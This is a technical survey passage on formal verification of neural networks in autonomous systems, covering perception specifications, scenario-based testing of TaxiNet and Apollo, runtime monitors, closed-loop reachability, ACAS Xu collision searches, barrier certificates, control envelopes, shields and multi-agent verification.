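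The right answer also depends on the task. In Wing's example, a network that finds cars on the road should ignore a dent in a car's side, while a network that inspects cars in a factory should not.

### Properties that avoid the definition

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness. For a network $N$, an image $x$ and a limit $\varepsilon$, the property is

$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i, \text{ then } N(x') = N(x).$$

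A verifier can check the robustness formula because the formula does not mention pedestrians. If the network misses a pedestrian in $x$, a proof of robustness guarantees that it also misses her in every nearby image. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing $N(x)$ with the label, so it is only as reliable as the label.

The property also excludes most changes that occur on a road. If dusk halves the brightness of a scene, a pixel value of 200 falls to 100, but a proof for changes of up to 8 steps covers only 192 to 208. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can change values just as much along the edge of a dark coat against a white wall. A verifier can treat dimming separately by setting $x' = cx$ and letting $c$ range from 0.5 to 1, which leaves a single variable. But someone has to anticipate dimming, and rain, glare and shadows each need their own formula.

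Monotonicity is a property of networks whose inputs have a meaning and an order. If a network computes braking force $f(d, v)$ from the distance $d$ to an obstacle and the speed $v$, one can require that

$$d_1 \le d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(d_1, v) \ge f(d_2, v),$$

so that the car never brakes less because an obstacle is closer. As with global robustness, the verifier has to compare two copies of the network.

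Fairness has several definitions. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outputs, and a verifier can check a simple version by comparing two inputs that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex. A network could pass this check and still rely on another input that is closely correlated with sex. Group fairness, as Dolcetti and colleagues describe it, requires equal approval rates across groups, so it depends on the population as well as the network. These definitions can conflict with accuracy and with each other. If 50 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 20 of 100 in another, a model that predicts every repayment correctly would approve 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. This violates group fairness, but verification cannot settle whether it is unfair.

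A network can be robust or monotone and still give wrong outputs. For example, a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust, and one that never brakes is monotone. Input-output rules, such as those for ACAS Xu, are stronger because they state what the right output is. But they need inputs that people can reason about, so they are hard to write for images, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

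### From the braking distance back to the detector

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* avoids this difficulty by proposing to specify the whole car instead of the detector. A minimum distance is defined in terms of positions, which a simulator provides exactly, rather than pixels.

The braking car from the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 35 metres to stop once the network reports an obstacle. Suppose the network processes one image every half second, or every 10 metres, and the controller brakes fully after the first report. If a stationary obstacle comes into view at 65 metres, the network receives images of it at 65, 55, 45 and 35 metres. The car stops in time if and only if the network reports the obstacle in at least one of these four images.

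This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy on every image, because the network may miss the obstacle three times out of four. But a proof that the car stops still needs several assumptions from different places:

- The stopping distance comes from physics and from measurements of the brakes and the road.
- The consequence of a report comes from the controller's program, which a model checker can analyse.
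- That the obstacle is visible from 65 metres is an assumption about bends, fog and other vehicles.
- That the network reports it at least once has to come from the network, and nobody can prove this for all obstacles.

Test data can support the last assumption, but the data are easy to misread. If the network misses 5% of obstacles in single images and its errors are independent, it misses an obstacle in all four images about six times in a million. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the four images show the same person in the same coat and light. If whatever hides her in one image hides her in all of them, the network misses her in all four close to 5% of the time.

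The property also doesn't rule out false alarms. A car that brakes all the time never hits a stationary obstacle, so the designer needs a second requirement that limits unnecessary braking.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive such assumptions automatically. They model the controller and the vehicle as a finite transition system and let the perception network return any output. An algorithm marks the states in which the safety property fails, then works backwards to mark every state from which no network output can prevent failure. The output sequences that avoid all marked states form the weakest assumption, which a network satisfies exactly when it keeps the modelled system safe. The calculation resembles the one that found a safe strategy for the railway controller.

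They applied the method to TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. When distance and angle are each divided into three ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the assumption has 7 states and took less than 0.1 seconds to compute. When distance is divided into 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states, and the assumption has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

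The algorithm extracts rules for single images from a version of the assumption that also mentions the aircraft's true position. One rule covers images taken when the aircraft is far to the right and points further right. It allows the network to return three of the nine possible estimates: far right and pointing right, far right and pointing straight, or near the centre and pointing right. Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. Such rules are stricter than the assumption because they don't depend on what the network reported earlier. In the braking example, the corresponding rule would require a report at 35 metres even if the car had already started to brake at 45.

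Păsăreanu and colleagues think it is infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because nobody can precisely model the camera and all possible lighting. They use the assumption to monitor the network during operation, or the rules to test and train it. For monitoring, they also computed a version that refers only to the network's estimates, since the aircraft does not know its true position. That version works because the aircraft starts on the centreline in the model, which predicts exactly how each command moves it. In a real crosswind, the aircraft could drift off the line while every estimate still looked acceptable.

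This kind of monitor would not work for the braking car. The car's detector reports nothing both when the road is empty and when it misses a pedestrian, so the monitor needs a second source of information, such as radar.

### How freely may the environment behave?

An environment model that allows any behaviour leads to useless counterexamples, such as a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres in front of the car. One remedy is to assume that nobody appears less than 35 metres ahead, but that is false in any town. Another is to change the controller so that the car slows to 8 metres per second beside parked vans. It can then stop within 8 metres, so the proof needs only a much weaker assumption about people behind the vans.

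Another option is to describe which situations are likely. Scenic, a programming language from the University of California, Berkeley, lets an engineer write a short program that defines a probability distribution over scenes. In one such program, a pedestrian waits between 7 and 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres into the road, hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds and walks on. Another language for this purpose is OpenSCENARIO DSL, the subject of *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026). That paper distinguishes functional scenarios (described in ordinary words), abstract scenarios (formal constraints), logical scenarios (ranges of values) and concrete scenarios (every value fixed).

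*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a toolkit that searches such scenes for failures. VerifAI draws a scene, runs the whole system in a simulator and computes a score for how far the run was from breaking the specification. If the car must stay more than 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5, and a negative score is a violation. Some of the toolkit's search methods use the scores to choose the next scenes. In one test, a car had to steer around traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. VerifAI found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle was orange, and the car crashed.

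The most detailed case study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), again concerns TaxiNet, this time on a runway. The researchers varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and direction. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Boeing, which built the system, did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not guess the gaps in the training data.

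The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of over 4,000 simulated runs. It did badly in the early morning, where another runway crossed its own, and on clear afternoons. The afternoon failures were harder to explain because the images were bright. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They then replaced the network's estimates with the true values and reran the failures. Every rerun met the requirement, so the network was responsible for all the original failures.

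They retrained the network on simulated images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the program's range | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

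The extra scenes improved results at the crossing but worsened them elsewhere. In a separate attempt, the researchers added images of the crossing to the random scenes and trained further, and the share of successful runs fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype not intended for deployment.

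In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a second team (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the hesitating pedestrian described above, both in simulation and on a test track. The track runs used a real car with the open-source driving software Apollo, and a dummy on a moving platform. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% brought the car within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The team chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track. Cases that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15 track runs, while those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8, including one collision. With only eight runs, the latter result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

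The team's diagnosis of the six unsafe track runs supports specifying the whole system, because a perfect pedestrian detector would probably have prevented only one of them. The team attributes that run, the collision, to perception, since Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. It attributes another run to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk, and the other four to planning, because the software kept switching between yielding and overtaking.

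Even a minimum distance must be defined carefully. The team measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper and 0.95 metres from the side. A distance of 2.5 metres therefore leaves 0.4 metres in front of the car but 1.55 metres beside it, so some violations were not near-collisions.

The 2% rate of unsafe simulated runs applies to the scenes the program generates. It would equal the rate on real roads only if real pedestrians hesitated as the program assumes. The simulator may also be wrong. In one case, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. After comparing the recorded paths, Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

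### Checking the assumptions on the road

When engineers cannot prove an assumption, they can have the system test it during operation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what they should specify for each condition a monitor checks. The right-hand column applies the list to the braking car.

| To specify | Braking car |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The road allows braking at 8 metres per second every second |
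| The signal and how often it updates | An estimate of grip from the wheels, ten times a second |
| The threshold | An estimate below 8 |
| The response and its deadline | Slow down before an obstacle comes into range |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The driver, or the system once the estimate recovers |

The deadline is the hardest part. On a wet road with half the grip, the car needs 60 metres to stop. If the monitor acts only when the network reports an obstacle, and that obstacle is 50 metres away, the car will hit it. The car has to slow to about 14.8 metres per second as soon as the grip falls, so that it can again stop within 35 metres.

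Monitors can fail too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions incomplete coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds and so many alerts that people stop responding. A monitor for grip would not have detected the shadow that caused TaxiNet's error.

Aircraft engineers call the conditions under which a component should work its operational design domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes deriving each learned component's domain from that of the whole aircraft system, much as engineers already divide up requirements. The domain then serves as a written environment model, which engineers can narrow when a component fails. Excluding runway crossings would have removed one cause of TaxiNet's failures without retraining, but a pilot or another system would have to steer the aircraft across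 them.

A regulator still has to decide which properties, proved for which domain, are sufficient. Standards for conventional safety-critical software specify what a product must satisfy before anyone may use it. In December 2025, Dolcetti and colleagues called on regulators to likewise demand guarantees from developers of machine-learning systems, but they did not propose a particular property or threshold.

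### Learning the specification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* argues that a "likely specification" mined from data by an algorithm could be enough for testing a learned component, even if it is not exact. For instance, if the smallest gap in a thousand safe drives was 12 metres, the algorithm might propose "the gap is always at least 12 metres". An engineer has to review such a rule, because the drives may have been safe by luck or may not have included heavy traffic. The rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues extract are more reliable in this respect because they come from the controller and a stated safety property, but they depend on the model of the aircraft.

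In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to state properties about images without defining their content. They rely on an encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector of numbers and tends to give similar scenes similar vectors. An engineer supplies a few reference images of a concept, such as an empty robot gripper. The concept counts as present when the current image's vector is within a threshold distance $\epsilon$ of at least one reference vector. Temporal logic then combines such conditions, as it combined conditions on the positions of trains.

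In one example, the property is that the gripper never holds the object, and the threshold $\epsilon$ is 0.409. The distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold, so the monitor raises an alert there. The gripper has indeed grasped the object in that image.

The threshold comes from recordings in which people know when the concept is present. One method picks the value that best balances missed cases against false alarms. The second method takes the largest distance at which the concept was still present in each recording. With 19 recordings and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest of these distances. For a new recording from the same source, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of recognising the concept in every image that shows it. In a simulated driving task, the second method raised the share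 of true cases that the monitor caught from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

On recordings of real robots, the monitor reached an average F1 score of 0.813. (F1 combines the two shares just mentioned, and 1 is perfect.) A model that processes both images and text scored 0.390 when asked whether the robot had completed each step. This comparison is weak evidence about what current models can do, because it covers only five episodes and used a 2024 model with about two billion parameters. In simulation, where the two competing methods also used image vectors, the monitor averaged 0.817, only slightly above the better method's 0.790.

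Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret these conditions and that the method depends on how well the encoder separates the concepts. The method identified the order of the steps correctly in four of the five real episodes and failed in one where the encoder represented the steps similarly. A proof based on such a condition could establish that the vectors stay within the threshold, but whether that means "no pedestrian in the road" would still depend on the encoder, which is another network that nobody has verified.

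## What can be proved about a network that acts over time?

A controller can be unsafe even if every output satisfies a well-chosen property, because each action changes the next input. Suppose a car is $x$ metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and at each step a network moves it sideways by $u$ metres, so that its new position is $x' = x + u$. A network that computes $u = -2.5x$ always steers towards the centre, as one might require, but it moves the car to $x' = -1.5x$. A car that starts 1 metre to the right is therefore 1.5 metres to the left after one step and 2.25 metres to the right after two, and it soon leaves the road.

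The ACAS Xu proofs of 2017 have the same limitation, since each covers one piece of advice. To prove that two aircraft will not collide, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop, the combined system in which the controller and its environment affect each other at every step. Control engineers call the physical part of the environment the plant and usually describe it with differential equations $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where $x$ lists quantities such as positions and speeds, and $u$ is the network's output. The network typically reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between.

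### Following a set of states

Most closed-loop verifiers compute a reachable set up to a time limit:

1. Start with the set of all allowed starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs over this set, as for any other query about a network.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose every state that the plant can pass through before the network's next decision.
4. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, take the states at the moment of the next decision as the new set, and repeat.

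The railway search also worked outwards from the starting states, but it listed exactly the states it could reach. Here each set contains infinitely many states, and the verifier can usually only enclose it in a somewhat larger shape. If that shape contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive. The verifier can then split the starting set into smaller pieces, or simulate single runs to look for a real violation.

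The excess in each enclosure also becomes part of the next starting set. A better controller for the car, $u = -0.5x$, halves the distance to the centre at every step. If the car starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres to the right, $u$ lies between −0.55 and −0.45. A verifier that treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated intervals computes a new position between $0.9 - 0.55 = 0.35$ and $1.1 - 0.45 = 0.65$, but the true range is 0.45 to 0.55. The lower bound of 0.35 is too low because it combines position 0.9 with the steering for position 1.1.

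The verifier turns an interval of width $w$ into one of width $w + 0.5w = 1.5w$, while the true width falls to $0.5w$.

| Step | True positions (metres) | Unrelated intervals (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.14 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.014 to 0.017 | −1.12 to 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.0009 to 0.0011 | −5.77 to 5.77 |

After ten steps, the computed width has grown by a factor of about 58, while the true width has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original value. The car is almost exactly in the centre, but the verifier cannot rule out that it has left the road.

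The remedy is to record how the action depends on the state. If the position is $x = 1 + 0.1e$, with $e$ between −1 and 1, then the steering is $u = -0.5 - 0.05e$ and their sum is $0.5 + 0.05e$, which gives the exact range. A real network is not linear, but a verifier may be able to show that $u = -0.5x + r$, with an error $r$ between −0.01 and 0.01. At each step, the controller then halves the width of the range and the approximation error adds 0.02, so the width settles at 0.04 instead of growing.

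*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, a 2023 paper, gives an example with two state variables. The closed loop is

$$\dot{x} = \begin{bmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ -2 & -5 \end{bmatrix} x,$$

whose eigenvalues are −3 and −4, so every disturbance dies out. An interval method that ignores how the controller depends on the state fails to detect this. The paper's preferred method works from the combined equation.

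Other methods track the dependence around the loop symbolically. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) describes both the network and the plant by linear expressions in shared variables, like $e$ above, and then by polynomials. For the plant, many tools use Taylor models, each a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that covers the remaining error. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN to closed loops, combines linear bounds for the network with a Taylor model of the plant.

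### What the tools can prove

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) runs a yearly "friendly competition" with a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, in which four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks of varying difficulty.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Decisions | Result |
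|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 6 | 5 s | 50 | 4 tools proved it |
| Cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | 20 | 3 tools proved it |
| Robot that must avoid an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | 2 tools proved it |
| Quadrotor that must hold its altitude | 12 | 5 s | 50 | 2 tools proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | 3 tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 40 s | 40 | no tool settled it |
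| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | no tool settled it |

The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The starting sets are small too. In the first benchmark, the rear car's position varies by one metre and its speed by 0.2.

The last row illustrates how much harder it is to verify a closed loop than a single decision. In 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti took hundredths of a second to check single pushes by a pole-balancing network. The 2026 benchmark uses a different controller and tests whether the pole is upright and the cart centred, to within 0.001, between 8 and 10 seconds after the start. CORA proved this only after reducing each variable's starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original region. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the many control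 steps make the enclosures too loose. They attribute the difficulty of the spacecraft benchmark to its nonlinear specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft.

The choice of method can matter more than the number of state variables. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was a hundredth as wide.

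Training also affects how easily a controller can be verified. The robot in the table has a standard controller. A second controller has the same architecture and task but was trained on sets of states instead of single states. All four tools verified it, and CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds.

One disagreement in the results comes from the environment model. Three tools proved that a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds swings into the required range in time and stays there, but immrax reported a violation. It cannot model a controller that holds its output between decisions, so it models the network as reacting continuously, which makes the pendulum arrive too late. For a controller that runs on a computer, the sampled model, in which the output is held between decisions, is closer to what will happen. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous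 Time* (2024) deliberately studies controllers that act continuously and calls this the most accurate possible model.

A proof from any of these tools covers both the network and the plant model, but only for the stated number of seconds. The 2026 results were nearly the same as in 2025, except that JuliaReach ran faster.

### Collisions in ACAS Xu

The forward method suits small starting sets, but a collision-avoidance system has to work for any encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore searched backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and immediately, all of which favour the system.

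They also changed the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before the network reads it. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so the verifier can simply run it on each of them. This works for a network of any size, provided that it has few inputs. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide all near-collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) into about 1.27 million small sets.
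2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last turn.
3. Run the networks on the grid points there, and keep only those at which they really advise that turn.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can lead to this collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the search has found a complete path from a legitimate start to a collision.

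It found such paths within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding, the original networks also led to near-collisions. In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. Katz and colleagues had proved several properties of these same networks in 2017.

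Random simulation would have been a poor substitute because it rarely produced collisions. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft also approached each other vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Those speeds are close to or above the speed of sound, and the original system had a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof applies to the version with rounding, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the product. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could close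 this gap by enlarging the sets.

### Proofs without a time limit

A driver may keep cruise control on for hours, so a proof that covers five seconds is of limited use. The usual way to remove this time limit is to find an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in one step. The system therefore stays in the set forever. For the car with $u = -0.5x$, the positions from −1.1 to 1.1 are an invariant, because the next position always lies between −0.55 and 0.55. The verifier has to analyse only one step, so its errors cannot build up, and it can split the set finely enough to keep them from affecting the proof. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, a 2023 paper, uses such invariants for a controller together with its environment.

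A barrier certificate describes the invariant by a function $B$. For a system that moves in steps, it must meet three conditions:

- $B(x) \le 0$ for every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ for every unsafe state.
- If $B(x) \le 0$, then $B(x') \le 0$ for every possible next state $x'$.

In continuous time, the last condition becomes $\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, N(x)) < 0$ wherever $B(x) = 0$, where $N$ is the network. The motion at the edge of the safe set therefore always points inwards.

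A Lyapunov function $V$ shows instead that the system settles at a target, say $x = 0$. It must be continuous, with $V(0) = 0$ and $V(x) > 0$ everywhere else. It must also decrease at every step within a closed, bounded region that the system cannot leave. For the car, $V(x) = x^2$ works, since $V(x') = 0.25x^2$.

Finding such a function by hand is difficult for a complicated system, so researchers train a neural network to act as $B$ or $V$. Training uses sample states, so it doesn't guarantee that the required conditions hold everywhere in the region. A verifier then checks them for all states in the region, and any violation it finds can serve as a new training example. If the check succeeds, the proof is valid regardless of how the function was found. The conditions involve the controller and the plant's equations, so the proof covers both.

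Checking the certificate is the bottleneck. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) reported in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that, for continuous time, nobody had verified such a certificate for anything beyond simple linear controllers. Checking is also difficult close to the target. At $x = 0.001$, the function $x^2$ decreases by only $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per step, which is less than the slack in most bounds, so verifiers usually leave out a small region around the target. This probably explains the ring-shaped region in the drone benchmark of the 2026 network competition. α,β-CROWN's success on that benchmark suggests that stability checks have become practical at least for very small controllers.

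### Borrowing a proof from control theory

Teuber and colleagues avoid having to learn a certificate by using control envelopes, many of which control theorists have already proved safe. A control envelope specifies which actions are allowed in each state, without choosing among them. If a network only ever picks allowed actions, the envelope's safety proof also covers the network, for any length of time.

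Suppose a car approaches a slower one. The gap is $d$ metres, the closing speed is $v$ metres per second, and the brakes can reduce $v$ by 8 metres per second every second. Full braking avoids a crash if $d > v^2/16$. If the controller acts every half second, a simple envelope allows it to keep its speed when

$$d - 0.5v > \frac{v^2}{16},$$

because it can then still brake at the next decision. At a closing speed of 20, it may keep its speed at a gap of 40 metres ($30 > 25$) but must brake at 33 metres ($23 < 25$). Engineers prove once, in a logic for programs that interact with differential equations, that every controller within the envelope is safe. The remaining question is whether the network chooses an allowed action in every state of the invariant, and this concerns only a single output.

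A property of one output can be enough if someone has derived it from a proof about the whole loop, which no one had done for "always steer towards the centre".

The term $v^2$ is a problem because most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight pieces and pass the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. Any counterexample the verifier finds may be an artefact of the straight pieces. But a ReLU network is exactly linear in some region around the counterexample, so a solver can test the original formula there using only the network's few inputs. The method is therefore sound and complete.

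They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, for cases where the intruding aircraft is in level flight. Each network has 270 ReLUs and handles a different previous piece of advice.

| Previous advice | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 |
| Six kinds of advice to climb or descend | all unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 each |

In one unsafe case, the network tells the pilot to climb and then reverses its advice, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. For each of the six unsafe networks, the tool listed every unsafe region, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network, which developers could use for retraining. The two positive results leave out the advice "clear of conflict" and assume that the intruder neither climbs nor descends. When the intruder was allowed to do so, a partial search found counterexamples for these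 two networks as well.

Another case study is a controller that steers an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that unlikely gusts, which tests had not revealed, made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

Temporal logic can express more than safety and stability. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) allow the property to be any formula of linear temporal logic and the network to remember earlier observations. They show that no algorithm can settle all such questions when time is unlimited. They search for invariants to prove a property and for "lassos" to refute one. A lasso is a finite run that returns to an earlier state, so the system could repeat the loop forever, as train 1 could while train 2 waited.

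### A network as the proof

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as the proof rather than as the system being verified. The verified system is an ordinary hardware design, which is a reactive system with no learned parts.

They combine the design with the automaton of violating runs from standard model checking, which accepts a run if the run visits certain "accepting" states infinitely often. To prove that this never happens, it is enough to find a ranking function $V$ of the design's state $s$ and the automaton's state $q$ such that, for every step to $(s', q')$,

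$$V(s, q) \ge V(s', q'), \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(s, q) > V(s', q') \text{ if } q \text{ is accepting}.$$

$V$ must take values that cannot decrease forever, such as whole numbers from 0 upwards. A run can then visit accepting states only finitely often, so no run violates the specification.

Suppose a timer counts down from 1,000 and then rings. The specification is that it eventually rings, and the automaton stays in an accepting state until it does. The remaining count works as $V$ because it falls by one at every step before the ring. A method that follows runs forwards would need about a thousand steps to reach the ring, while checking $V$ involves only one step from an arbitrary state.

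For real designs, a network learns $V$. The procedure runs the design from random states, records pairs of successive states, and trains the network until $V$ meets the conditions on every recorded pair. For steps from an accepting state, the loss is $\mathrm{ReLU}(V(s',q') - V(s,q) + \epsilon)$, which is zero only if $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$. For other steps, the loss omits $\epsilon$. The procedure then converts the network to the fixed-width binary numbers that the hardware uses, and a solver checks the conditions for all possible states. If the solver finds a violation, training resumes with that example.

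Giacobbe and colleagues tested this on 194 standard problems. For time limits below five hours, their prototype completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv and 11% more than the leading commercial model checker. It was faster than the commercial tool on 75% of the tasks. The method can fail to find a ranking function even when the design is correct, because the conditions must hold in all states, including those the design never reaches, and because training may not succeed.

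Here the proof covers only the hardware design. The network needs no verification beyond the check, and nobody has to deploy it. Engineers already write formal specifications for circuits, so the difficulties with specifying perception don't arise.

### Shields

A developer who cannot verify a controller can restrict it while it runs. A shield checks each action that a learned policy proposes and replaces any not proved safe in a model. For example, starting from any of 14 states, the railway controller can keep the trains apart, so a shield could let a learned policy set the light freely unless its choice would allow the trains to leave those states.

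The envelope for the approaching car can serve as a shield in the same way. At a gap of 33 metres and a closing speed of 20, the shield would override a network's command to maintain speed and apply the brakes. Teuber and colleagues describe ModelPlex, a tool that derives such checks automatically from a proved envelope. They use the resulting formulas to verify a network in advance, while a shield evaluates the formulas during operation. The six unsafe aircraft networks would fail the advance check, but a shield could still block their unsafe advice whenever a safe alternative exists.

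What engineers verify in this case is the model of the plant and the rule, and the network can be of any size. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model includes everything the plant can do. A shield that assumes a dry road will brake too late on a wet one.
- The system starts in a state from which a safe action exists.
- The shield can evaluate its rule and override the network before the next action is due.
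- The measured state is correct. A shield gives no protection against the errors of a camera network that it relies on itself.

Even when these assumptions hold, frequent overrides can make a policy perform badly because it may never have learned to act in the situations that follow an override. Some researchers therefore apply the shield during training, so the policy learns to conform to it.

Developers often use reinforcement learning where nobody has written down the equations, which makes a good model even more necessary. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a June 2026 overview, lists producing "correct and useful abstractions of the learning environment" among the field's current challenges.

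## Can multi-agent systems with neural agents be verified?

When researchers verify a single controller, they treat every other agent as part of the environment. Bak and Tran, for example, assumed that the intruding aircraft flies straight, but a real intruder may carry the same collision-avoidance system and react to the first aircraft. To verify both aircraft together, researchers have had to combine network verification with the older multi-agent methods.

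Lomuscio and others at Imperial College London extended the 2017 encoding towards multi-agent systems with neural agents over several years. They call an agent neural if a neural network computes its perception or choice of action.

| Year | Agents | Properties | What an algorithm can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | one, no memory | reaching a set of states | NP-complete for a given number of steps |
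| 2019 | one, with memory | part of linear temporal logic | decidable for a given number of steps |
| 2020 | one, no memory, unpredictable environment | branching-time logic | PSPACE-hard and in coNEXPTIME for a given number of steps, undecidable without a limit |
| 2020 | several, whose networks only perceive | strategic logic | the same |
| 2025 | several, with memory | all of linear temporal logic | decidable for a given number of steps, undecidable without a limit |

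(For a problem in coNEXPTIME, a computer can check a proposed counterexample in exponential time.)

### One network in a loop

In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) began with an agent that sees the whole state $s$ of its environment. A ReLU network $N$ outputs the action, and a function $t$ gives the next state $s' = t(s, N(s))$. If $t$ is piecewise linear, Lomuscio and Maganti's constraints can describe both $t$ and $N$. To check whether the system can reach a bad state in $n$ steps, the tool makes $n$ copies of the network and environment and feeds the state from each copy into the next. This produces a single mixed-integer program, much like a query about one network $n$ times as deep.

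The proof that this problem is NP-complete relies on an argument by Katz and colleagues. Sälzer and Lange later repaired that argument, and their repairs also apply to this proof. For an unlimited number of steps, the method adds steps until no new states appear, as in the railway search. If there are infinitely many states, the method may never finish.

The test case was a pendulum that a network tries to hold upright. Each step needed about 1,200 constraints and 246 binary variables. Checking one step took 0.06 seconds, and checking eight took 77 to 150 seconds, depending on the angle in the property. Each step simulates 0.05 seconds, so eight steps cover 0.4 seconds of motion.

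Akintunde and colleagues also report that the network lets the pendulum speed up as it falls to the left, but not to the right, and suggest that biased training data may be the cause. The evidence for this asymmetry is doubtful. The two queries were supposed to cover mirror-image regions, with the pendulum leaning between 0.20 and 0.39 radians, but the printed counterexample starts at a lean of only 0.049 radians.

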